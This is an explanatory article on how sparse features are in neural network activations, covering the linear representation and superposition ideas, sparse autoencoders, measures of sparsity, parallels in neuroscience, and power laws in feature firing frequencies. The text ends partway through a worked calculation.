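# Sparsity of features in neural network activations

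## What it means for a feature to be active

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes one activation vector per token. The network's design fixes the vector's length, d, typically at a few hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector contains information about the input, such as that the text is in Korean or mentions a particular bridge. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this way.

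Many researchers believe that a network represents a very large number of features, but that only a few are present in any one activation vector. Researchers disagree about why this sparsity hypothesis should hold and to what extent. Some think features are sparse because the things they represent are rare, while others think the methods of analysis impose the sparsity on the data. A third view is that part of every activation vector is dense, with features that are active on a large share of inputs.

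### Features as directions

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. A neuron here means a single coordinate of an activation vector, in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons in image classifiers fit this arrangement, such as those that respond only to curves. Such neurons seem to be uncommon in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is usually called "polysemantic".

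Most current work therefore treats a feature as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors. A direction is a list of d numbers, scaled to length 1, any number of which may be nonzero. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Such arithmetic is less dependable than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved a reported 75% of analogies on an early test and under 30% on a larger one.

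Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, applied the idea to activation vectors in general. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. With a constant term, which Bricken and colleagues include, the model reads:

x ≈ b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Here x is the activation vector, n is the number of features the network represents, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is the coefficient of feature i on this input, and b is a vector that is the same for all inputs. A feature is active when its coefficient is not zero, and k is the number of active features. Most work also assumes that coefficients are never negative, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree.

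The model is linear only in the step from features to activation vector, where the features' contributions are added together. The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For example, a network may need many layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic.

Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues did not want to count every function of the input, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They also did not want to require that people understand the property, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may use chemical structure that nobody has discovered yet. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Nobody therefore has an independent list of a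 real network's features, so their number, n, is unknown.

### Sparsity as a separate claim

The equation does not require most of the coefficients to be zero. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) states sparsity as a separate assumption, that a typical activation vector can be approximated well with only k features, where k is much smaller than d.

Any d linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional activation space can be combined to produce every activation vector exactly, so a description with d active features would not be informative. An accurate description with 50 active features in a space of 4,000 dimensions would be, at least if the list of candidate directions is not so long that a choice of 50 could fit any vector.

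Usage varies between papers on this point. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes sparsity in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis, along with the conditions that directions far outnumber dimensions and are nearly orthogonal. It requires the number of active features, k, to be small compared with the number of directions rather than the number of dimensions, d, which is a weaker requirement. With a million directions in 4,000 dimensions, a code with 4,000 active features would meet it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also treats sparsity as part of the hypothesis, but separates the older work on word analogies from the newer formulation, in which each representation is a sparse sum of attributes. The word analogies concern differences between vectors and involve no claim about how many features are active.

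Linearity and sparsity are separate claims, because either can fail without the other. Principal component analysis, which rewrites data along its directions of greatest variation, expresses every activation vector as a linear sum, but usually with nearly all d coefficients nonzero, so the description is linear without being sparse. Lee and colleagues list features that do not lie along single directions. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane. Such a feature can still be sparse, since most text does not mention a day of the week.

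Lee and colleagues regard the circles as evidence against the strong form of the linear hypothesis, in which all features are directions. The circles are consistent with the weak form, in which some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues doubt that this form is specific enough to be called a hypothesis. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued instead in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important property is that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. A circular feature can satisfy both conditions. An active weekday can still be counted as either one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features, and k depends on which count is used.

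Whether a feature counts as active also depends on how one describes it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activation vector, were 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. Both descriptions applied to the same board, but only the second matched a direction in the network.

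### Few per input, rare per feature

Sparsity is measured separately for each input. The L0 of an input is the number of its nonzero coefficients (k in the model above), so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Researchers usually report the average L0 over many inputs.

Rarity describes a single feature and is measured by its firing frequency, the fraction of inputs on which it is active. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) draws the same distinction for nerve cells, separating "population sparseness", measured across all cells for one stimulus, from "lifetime sparseness", measured for one cell across all stimuli.

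The two quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Imagine a table with one row per input and one column per feature, with a 1 wherever the feature is active and a 0 elsewhere. The sum of a row is the L0 of that input, and the average of a column is the firing frequency of that feature. If one adds up all the 1s in the table and divides by the number of inputs, the result is the mean L0. It is also the sum of the firing frequencies, p₁ to pₙ:

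mean L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The identity holds whether or not features tend to occur together. A network with 1,000,000 features and a mean L0 of 100 must have a mean firing frequency of 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, according to *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), about 0.5% of the neurons responded to any given natural picture, and each neuron responded strongly to less than 0.5% of the pictures. The two figures agree because they summarise the same table of responses. This agreement depends on counting each neuron as either active or inactive, however, and Foldiak and Endres note that the two averages can differ under measures that account for response strength.

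The identity fixes only the averages, which very different populations of features can share. In the example above, 50 features might be active on every input. The remaining 999,950 would then supply the other 50 active features, with a mean firing frequency of about 1 in 20,000. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an artificial test set with a less extreme spread. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with base firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, which results in an L0 of 34. The mean firing frequency is therefore about 1 in 480, which is not typical of either the common features or the rare ones.

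Rare features do not guarantee a sparse code. If every feature fired on 1 input in 10,000 but the network had 100 million features, the mean L0 (the average number of features active per input) would be 10,000, more than the number of dimensions in many models. The total number of features matters as much as their rarity, and it may be very large. Olah observed that a dictionary of 13 million features from the language model Claude had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model evidently had information about individual streets and small coffee shops. He inferred that the model had at least a hundred times more features, most of them correspondingly rarer. For L0 to stay the same with a hundred times more features, the mean firing frequency would have to be a hundred times lower.

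### Sparse neurons and sparse features

A layer can have few active features even when most of its neurons are active, because a feature's direction can spread over all coordinates of the activation vector. For example, two features in a four-dimensional space might have the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If an input gives the first a coefficient of 3 and the second a coefficient of 1, the activation vector is (2, 1, 2, 1). The two coefficients describe this vector completely, although none of its coordinates is zero. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a few dozen active features can likewise produce an activation vector with no zero coordinates.

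Counting zeros among the coordinates makes little sense in some parts of a network. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, has no nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear transformation to such a representation, and undoing it in the weights that follow, would give completely different coordinates without changing what the model computes. They use the word "neuron" only for layers where the architecture singles out the coordinates. Foldiak and Endres mention a definition of sparseness that fits this situation, in which a code is as sparse as the sparsest invertible linear transformation of it. The dictionaries used for language models go further by allowing more directions than dimensions.

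Conversely, sparse neurons need not correspond to clean features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, hoping that each neuron would stand for one thing, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain why with a small example. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally likely and never occur together, that each predicts a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both features.

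### The sparse autoencoder

The coefficients are not visible in the activation vector, so researchers have to infer them along with the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem of finding a set of directions (the dictionary) such that every data point is a sum of only a few of them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activation vectors from the network under study.

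An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list z of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than d. The decoder computes from z an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and e in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction, so the decoder has the same form as the linear model of activations. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 neurons and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents, which they trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

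Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the original and the approximation. This alone does not produce a sparse code, because an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input while using a large share of its latents. There are two common ways to force most entries of z to zero.

One way to make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) sparse is to add a penalty on the coefficients to the loss, usually λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|), known as the L1 penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Another method, TopK, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Under TopK every input has the same number of active latents, whereas a penalty lets the number vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses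 a variant of the penalty that acts directly on the number of active latents. In its SAEs, a latent counts as active only when its value exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each latent.

In all these designs, the person who trains the SAE strongly influences its L0. He et al. trained SAEs on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, with L0 targets of both 80 and 160. Neither target measures how many features are active in the model, and a poorly chosen target can distort the latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this on artificial data with a true L0 of 11. An SAE set to 11 recovered the true features exactly, while one set to 5 mixed correlated features together, and the error affected every latent.

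## How sparsity is measured

The usual measure of sparsity for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is L0, the number of features with nonzero activations on a given input. A weakly active feature adds as much to L0 as a strongly active one. Measures from signal processing, neuroscience and economics also depend on the sizes of the activations, and they can give very different results for the same vector.

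The vector (4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) illustrates how the measures differ. Its ten coefficients sum to 8, their squares sum to 22, and the largest is 4. In the formulas below, n is the number of coefficients, none of which is negative. L1 is their sum, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and max is the largest.

### Counting nonzero coefficients

The example has an L0 of 4 because its other six coefficients are exactly zero. An SAE produces exact zeros, but most other data contain noise, which turns zeros into small nonzero values. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) examines fifteen measures and concludes that noise makes L0 "completely inappropriate". *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph rewritten as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave patterns of various sizes. The great majority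 of the coefficients are nonzero, but a small fraction of them holds most of the image's energy.

Sparsity is often measured by counting only the coefficients above a threshold ε. For a vector with entries (4, 2, 1, 1) and six zeros, the count is four at ε = 0.5 but two at ε = 1.5, and nothing in the vector favors either threshold. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) measured the share of inactive units in a simulated visual cortex and noted that higher thresholds gave higher sparseness. The count also depends on the scale of the data. Doubling every coefficient in the example gives (8, 4, 2, 2) and six zeros, which raises the count at ε = 1.5 from two to four. Two layers whose activations differ in scale therefore need different thresholds.

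### Effective counts

Another approach is to give small coefficients less weight. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, divides each coefficient by L1 to obtain its share of the total, πᵢ. In the example the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. He then defines a family of measures with a parameter q:

s_q = (π₁^q + π₂^q + … + πₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

If k coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, every member of the family equals k, so the result can be read as an effective number of active coefficients. Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a community without giving full weight to those with very few individuals. The larger q is, the less the small coefficients contribute. Four members are in common use, some of them as limits of the formula:

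- q = 0 gives L0, which is 4 in the example.
- q = 1 gives 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares in bits. H is 1.75 here, so the effective number is about 3.4.
- q = 2 gives the participation ratio, L1²/L2². This is 64/22, or about 2.9.
- q = ∞ gives L1/max, which is 8/4 = 2.

Lopes shows that the value never increases as q grows, so each of the other three is a lower bound on L0. For the entropy version, He, Wang and colleagues prove that the effective number equals L0 multiplied by a factor that measures how evenly the total is divided among the nonzero coefficients. The factor is 1 when the nonzero coefficients are all equal and about 0.84 in the example.

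L1/max is the simplest and crudest of the effective counts, because it depends only on the total and the largest coefficient. The vector with two 4s and eight zeros also has an L1/max of 2, although it has two equally strong features where the example has one strong feature and three weaker ones. The participation ratio distinguishes them, as it is 2 for the vector with two 4s and 2.9 for the example. The name "participation ratio" is ambiguous because some authors compute the shares from squared coefficients, an alternative that Lopes mentions. That version gives 22²/274, or about 1.8, for the example.

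### Scores between 0 and 1

Neuroscientists often use the Treves-Rolls measure, which is the participation ratio divided by n:

Treves-Rolls = (L1/n)² / (L2²/n)

The example vector has a Treves-Rolls score, a, of 2.9/10, or about 0.29. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of signal traffic in mammalian brains, gives the range as 1/n when only one of n units is active to 1 when all are equally active, so a lower score means a sparser code. Other papers reverse the scale. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) reports (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), which gives 0.79 for the same vector. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists as advantages that the measure works for graded as well as on-off responses and requires no assumptions about how the responses are distributed. For on-off responses, the score equals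 the fraction of units that are active.

The Hoyer index also uses the ratio of L1 to L2, but a higher value means a sparser code:

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

It is 0 when all coefficients are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The example scores about 0.67.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures the inequality of wealth. If c₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest coefficient, then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎/L1) × (n − k + ½)/n

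The example scores 0.725, or about 0.73. A list of equal coefficients scores 0.

Hurley and Rickard judged their fifteen measures by six criteria, four of which come from the study of inequality. Sparsity should fall when part of a large coefficient's value is moved to a smaller one, and when every coefficient grows by the same amount. It should rise when one coefficient becomes very large, and when zeros are added to the list. It should stay the same when all coefficients are multiplied by a constant, and when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer index failed only on duplication, while L0 met only the criteria on multiplication and added zeros. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), which cites the 2009 version of the comparison, lists the pq-mean as also meeting all six.

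Hurley and Rickard's table appears to be wrong in marking the ratio L2/L1 as failing the criterion that sparsity should fall when every coefficient grows by the same amount. The Hoyer index meets this criterion, and for lists of the same length the two measures always rise and fall together. Adding 0.5 to each entry of Hurley and Rickard's test vector, (1, 3, 5), lowers L2/L1 from 0.66 to 0.64. The participation ratio, which is (L1/L2)², meets the criterion for the same reason.

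These criteria suit a measure of inequality better than a count of active features. Doubling both the number of features in a network and the number active on each input would leave the Gini index unchanged but double L0 and the participation ratio. Adding latents that never fire to a dictionary raises both the Gini and Hoyer indices, even though the same features are active. An effective count is more useful for measuring how many features an input activates.

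### How small values affect each measure

If noise changes each of the six zeros in the example to 0.01, L0 rises from 4 to 10 and the other measures barely change, as the first two columns of figures in the table show. The last two columns repeat the comparison for 10,000 coefficients, a realistic size for a dictionary, with the same four large values and 9,996 small ones.

| Measure | 6 zeros | 6 values of 0.01 | 9,996 zeros | 9,996 values of 0.01 |
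|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10,000 |
| L0 above 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy count | 3.36 | 3.53 | 3.36 | about 7,200 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 507 |
| L1/max | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 27.0 |
| Treves-Rolls | 0.291 | 0.295 | 0.0003 | 0.051 |
| Hoyer | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.993 | 0.783 |
| Gini | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.9997 | 0.074 |

In the long list, the small values add up to about 100, far more than the large values' total of 8, and most of the measures are no longer stable. The Gini index falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The proof by He, Wang and colleagues that their entropy measure resists noise assumes that the small coefficients make up only a small share of the total, which is true of the short list but not the long one. Only the thresholded count is unaffected, and it depends on a suitable choice of threshold.

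A similar problem has caused a disagreement in neuroscience. In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) examined recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, where some neurons fire strongly in response to pictures of one particular person. They defined a neuron's sparsity as the fraction of pictures that drive it above a threshold, and estimated that most neurons responded to about 0.1% of the pictures. Studies using the Treves-Rolls measure had reported values of 30 to 40%. Magyar and Collins argue that these values can be completely misleading, because they may mostly measure variation among weak responses. For example, a neuron that fires once for each of 99 pictures and 20 times for another has a Treves-Rolls score of 0.28, although only 1% of the pictures produce a strong response. They concede that a threshold can mislead too. Some neurons in the song system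 of zebra finches fire at varying high rates through much of a song, and a threshold well above their mean rate would make them look very sparse.

### Firing-frequency histograms

All these measures can also describe one feature across many inputs, but the usual tool for this is a histogram of firing frequencies. It shows, for example, how many features fire on 1 to 10% of inputs and how many on 0.1 to 1%. An average would hide this spread. Magyar and Collins found that a model with one firing frequency for all neurons fitted their data extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a good fit required two groups, with 7% of the neurons responding to 2.6% of the pictures and 93% responding to 0.1%. The average of about 0.28% describes neither group. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) replaces the two groups with a single skewed curve, which has two parameters instead of three.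 Such data may therefore not be enough to tell whether the neurons form two distinct groups or a continuous range.

The rare end of the histogram depends on the size of the sample. A neuron that responds to 0.1% of pictures has about a 90% chance of showing no response in an experiment with 100 pictures. Similarly, an SAE latent that fires once in ten million tokens will most likely appear dead in a sample of one million.

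A histogram also doesn't show which features fire together. Two features that are each active on half of all inputs might always fire together, so that L0 is either 0 or 2, or exactly one might fire on each input, so that L0 is always 1. The histogram is the same in both cases. Similarly, *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that with graded responses, the sparseness of single units over time can correlate poorly with the sparseness of the population on each image.

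### Measuring neurons or features

Each of these formulas works on both the raw coordinates of an activation vector and its dictionary coefficients, and the results can differ. In the four-dimensional example from the previous section, the activation vector (2, 1, 2, 1) has a participation ratio of 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. The two feature coefficients that produce this vector, 3 and 1, have a participation ratio of 1.6.

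Early work on language models measured sparsity over individual units. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, on about 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and computed L2/L1 for the activations of its 200-unit layers. Common input words tended to produce more concentrated activation vectors than rare ones. This suggests that training can concentrate a representation without an explicit sparsity penalty, but a measurement over units does not show how many features were active.

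In a transformer, measured sparsity also depends on where the activations are taken from. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) measured sparsity in GPT-2 at the hidden neurons of the feedforward layers, before their output joins the residual stream. It reports that the vectors in the residual stream "are not sparse at all", which describes their coordinates and does not settle whether features are sparse.

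### A test on language models

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested several small language models for sparse features. They learned a dictionary without training an SAE, by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty weighted by λ. To find the coefficients for an activation vector, their algorithm picked the dictionary direction with the largest dot product, set its coefficient to that product minus λ/2, and subtracted the direction, scaled by that coefficient, from the vector. It repeated this on the remainder as long as the next coefficient was positive.

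They wanted a metric that would not change if all activations were scaled up, would change only slightly when the activations did, and would equal k for data with k fully active features. They compared four candidates:

- the number of nonzero coefficients, averaged over inputs
- the final loss, meaning the reconstruction error plus the penalty
- the average coefficient norm, which is L1/max with the numerator and the denominator each averaged over inputs
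- the normalised loss, which is the final loss divided by λ times the average largest coefficient

The last two are equal when the reconstruction is perfect, because the loss then consists only of the penalty, λ × L1. Otherwise, the normalised loss also includes the part of the activation vector that the dictionary did not reproduce.

Deng and colleagues first tried these metrics on artificial data with known sparsity. They drew 1,024 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated 16,384 vectors with an average of *a* active features each. Each active feature had a coefficient drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After adding a little noise, they learned a dictionary of 2,048 directions, twice the true number. They took *a*/2 as the correct value because the average coefficient of an active feature was 0.5.

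The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss both stayed close to the true value up to about 20 (about 40 active features under the a/2 convention), then levelled off. The number of nonzero coefficients was too high throughout. The final loss depends on the scale of the data, so it was not comparable with the true value.

A useful metric should also give a different result for data without sparse features. Deng and colleagues used three controls of this kind: Gaussian noise, a heavy-tailed distribution made by giving Gaussian vectors extremely variable lengths, and Rademacher data, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss clearly separated all three from sparse data. The nonzero count did not reliably separate the heavy-tailed data from sparse data, and the final loss failed to separate the Gaussian data.

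These results mostly held when the set-up changed. The two successful metrics still worked with half or twice the noise, and with a dictionary four times too large they tracked the true number of active features up to about 16. In 64 dimensions they did not reliably distinguish data with 20 active features from the controls, probably because 20 is large relative to the number of dimensions. With 2,048 true features, eight times the number of dimensions, they were accurate up to about 32 active features.

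Deng and colleagues first tested the metric on real models using token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They analysed four small versions of BERT, three TinyStories models with 1 to 33 million parameters, and models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families. The dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance. The normalised loss for every model was far below that of Gaussian noise and within the range where the metric had been accurate on artificial data. Larger embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the dimension. Many directions were easy to interpret. For example, the three strongest for the GPT-2 token "season" related to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

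The second test covered every layer of the four BERT models, using activations from Wikipedia abstracts. The dictionaries had 16 times as many elements as the activations had dimensions. All layers were sparse by the normalised loss. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and sparsity increased again towards the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect more high-level features, while the last layers keep only what is needed to predict a token. They used a different λ for each model, from 0.0027 to 0.01, to explain at least 98% of the variance in every layer. Since the normalised loss is divided by λ, comparisons between layers of one model are more reliable than comparisons between models.

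The controls were also fairly weak. All three had equal variance in every direction, whereas a real network's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Activation vectors close to a ten-dimensional subspace could be described with few coefficients even if they had no sparse features. Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the real activations would have been a stricter control, as would activations from an untrained network.

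The artificial data had at most eight features per dimension. Deng and colleagues warn that their metrics may fail when features outnumber dimensions by much more, because sparse data then begin to look Gaussian. Each direction appears too rarely for the algorithm to learn it, and a sum of many directions it has not learned is hard to distinguish from noise. This matters for current language models, where a dictionary of several million directions in a few thousand dimensions implies a thousand or more features per dimension.

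Nobody appears to have published results of the same test on larger models. The L0 values reported for those models' SAEs are not a substitute, because they depend on the training settings.

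## The view that features are sparse because what they stand for is rare

Even without measuring activations, there is reason to expect sparse features, because most of the properties a network could usefully represent are absent from most of its inputs. Few sentences mention any particular politician, a file of source code normally uses one programming language out of hundreds, and most patches of a photograph do not show a dog's ear. If the network has a feature for each such property, and the feature is inactive whenever the property is absent, nearly all features will be inactive on any one input. On this view, features are sparse because the properties they represent are rare in the world, and the network picks up that rarity from its data.

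### Rarity as an assumption

Elhage and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in their work on toy models. They needed artificial data that resembled real features, so they assumed that many features occur only rarely, that useful features greatly outnumber neurons, and that features differ in how much they help with the task.

Their case for rarity consists of examples. Most positions in an image do not contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. Edges are very common in photographs but still missing from most positions, so the claim applies to common concepts as well as exotic ones.

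In the artificial data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an input has two active features on average. Elhage and colleagues usually gave every feature the same S, although in real data edges must be far more common than references to Martin Luther King. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary and mention an exponential or power-law distribution as natural alternatives.

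Since the experimenters chose S themselves, their experiments cannot show that real features are sparse. They show that a small network stores more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists sparsity among the toy model's assumptions: "Real-world concepts occur sparsely". To support this assumption, Elhage and colleagues cite older research on vision, particularly a discussion headed "Why Sparseness?" in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

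### Efficient coding and natural images

That research grew out of the efficient coding hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961. Barlow suggested that sensory neurons remove redundancy from natural signals so that they can transmit them with as few electrical pulses as possible. A code can do this only if it suits the signals an animal receives, so the hypothesis links neural activity to the statistics of the environment.

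Barlow later described the goal as a minimum-entropy code. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a value is. The entropies of the units in a code add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only if the units are statistically independent. If the code keeps all the information in the signal, the entropy of the whole code cannot fall, so lowering the sum of the unit entropies makes the units less dependent on each other. A unit that is active half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is active 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A unit that is active 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that is active 1% of the time, so the preference for quiet units comes from the aim of using few pulses.

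Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this into an experiment. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to represent any one image. They modelled a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are patterns of the same size as the patch. This is the linear model of activations from the first section, with pixels in place of neurons and with negative coefficients allowed. Their algorithm minimised

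Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I is the patch, φᵢ is a basis function, aᵢ is its coefficient, and σ is a scaling constant. The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the reconstruction error. S is now a function that grows with the size of the coefficient, so the second term penalises codes in which many coefficients are large. Olshausen and Field tried −e^(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x| for S(x), with similar results. The last, |x|, is the L1 penalty of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each patch, the algorithm found the best coefficients, then adjusted the basis functions in small steps to reduce the remaining error.

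Olshausen and Field started with 192 random basis functions and trained them on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. Nearly all of the resulting functions looked like short pieces of an edge. Each occupied a small part of the patch, had a definite orientation and responded to detail of a certain size. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, have the same three properties, though the functions were less elongated. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells.

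Earlier attempts with principal component analysis had not produced such functions. The principal components of natural images spread over the whole patch and look identical to those of noise with the same amplitude spectrum. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas a line involves at least three pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. When they generated a new image with the same statistics for all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, the lines disappeared, but matching the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels instead brought them back. The sparse code had therefore found structure in photographs that pairwise correlations miss.

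Learning also made the code sparser. Olshausen and Field measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. Kurtosis rose from 7.0 with the random basis functions to 20 with the learned ones, while the entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. Random patterns have no special relation to photographs, and Olshausen and Field attribute the positive kurtosis of the code they produce to the penalty. Because the penalty makes any code look somewhat sparse, only the rise in kurtosis is evidence about the images.

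They also tested the algorithm on three artificial datasets made of sparse components, one with overlapping components, and it recovered the components each time. The paper does not report a run on images without sparse structure, which would have shown how sparse a code the algorithm learns from such images.

### Power laws in firing frequencies

If features are rare because what they stand for is rare, they should fire at very unequal frequencies, since some things are far more common than others. Word frequencies are a familiar example. By Zipf's law, the i-th most common word in a large body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i. This is a power law, i^(−α), with an exponent α of about 1. A larger exponent means that frequency falls faster with rank. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite power laws in natural data as their reason for using a similar distribution in their artificial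 test set, although theirs is much flatter, with an exponent of 0.5.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the firing frequencies of features in a language model follow a power law. They trained three SAEs on 50 million activation vectors from the second layer of Gemma-2-2b and counted how often each latent fired on 100,000 new tokens. The SAEs had about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, of which 64, 128 and 256 respectively were active on each token. When the latents were ranked by frequency, those in the middle followed a power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired even less often than the law predicts.

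The law cannot hold for the most frequent latents either. If all the frequencies in the largest SAE were proportional to 1/i, the top latent would have to fire about 22 times per token for the frequencies to sum to 256, but a latent can fire at most once per token. The fit explained 87 to 89% of the variance, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because sorting the latents by frequency guarantees a falling curve, and many falling curves lie fairly close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

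The choice of layer may also matter. After only two layers, an activation vector probably still depends heavily on the current token, and many latents may respond to single words. The frequencies of those latents would then follow Zipf's law because word frequencies do. This would be consistent with the argument from rarity, but it would be weak evidence about the more abstract features of later layers.

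In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) found steeper power laws for images. They wanted to search photographs with a text-search formula that gives rare words more weight, so they needed to know whether an SAE's latents are as unequal in frequency as words. They used a vision model that divides each image into 729 patches, and an SAE with 18,432 latents, 16 of them active per patch. On seven datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food, the exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32. Only 0.25% to 1.83% of the latents in use appeared in more than half of the images. The frequent latents mostly reflected backgrounds and common textures, while the rare ones tended to capture details that distinguish kinds of object.

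These frequencies describe the SAE's output after Han and colleagues added up each latent's activity over all patches of an image and kept only the 16 strongest. Before this selection, about 3,133 latents were active per image, or 17% of the dictionary, compared with less than 0.1% per patch. A property that is rare in patches can be common in whole images, so a claim that features are rare needs to specify what counts as one input.

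### How many active features a power law implies

A large number of rare features can still add up to a dense code, as the first section showed. Whether they do depends mainly on the exponent. Suppose that a network has a million features and that the i-th most frequent one is active with probability 0.5/i. The first is active on half of all inputs, the second on a quarter, and the last on one input in two million. The mean L0 is the sum of these probabilities:

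0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.5 × 14.39 ≈ 7.2

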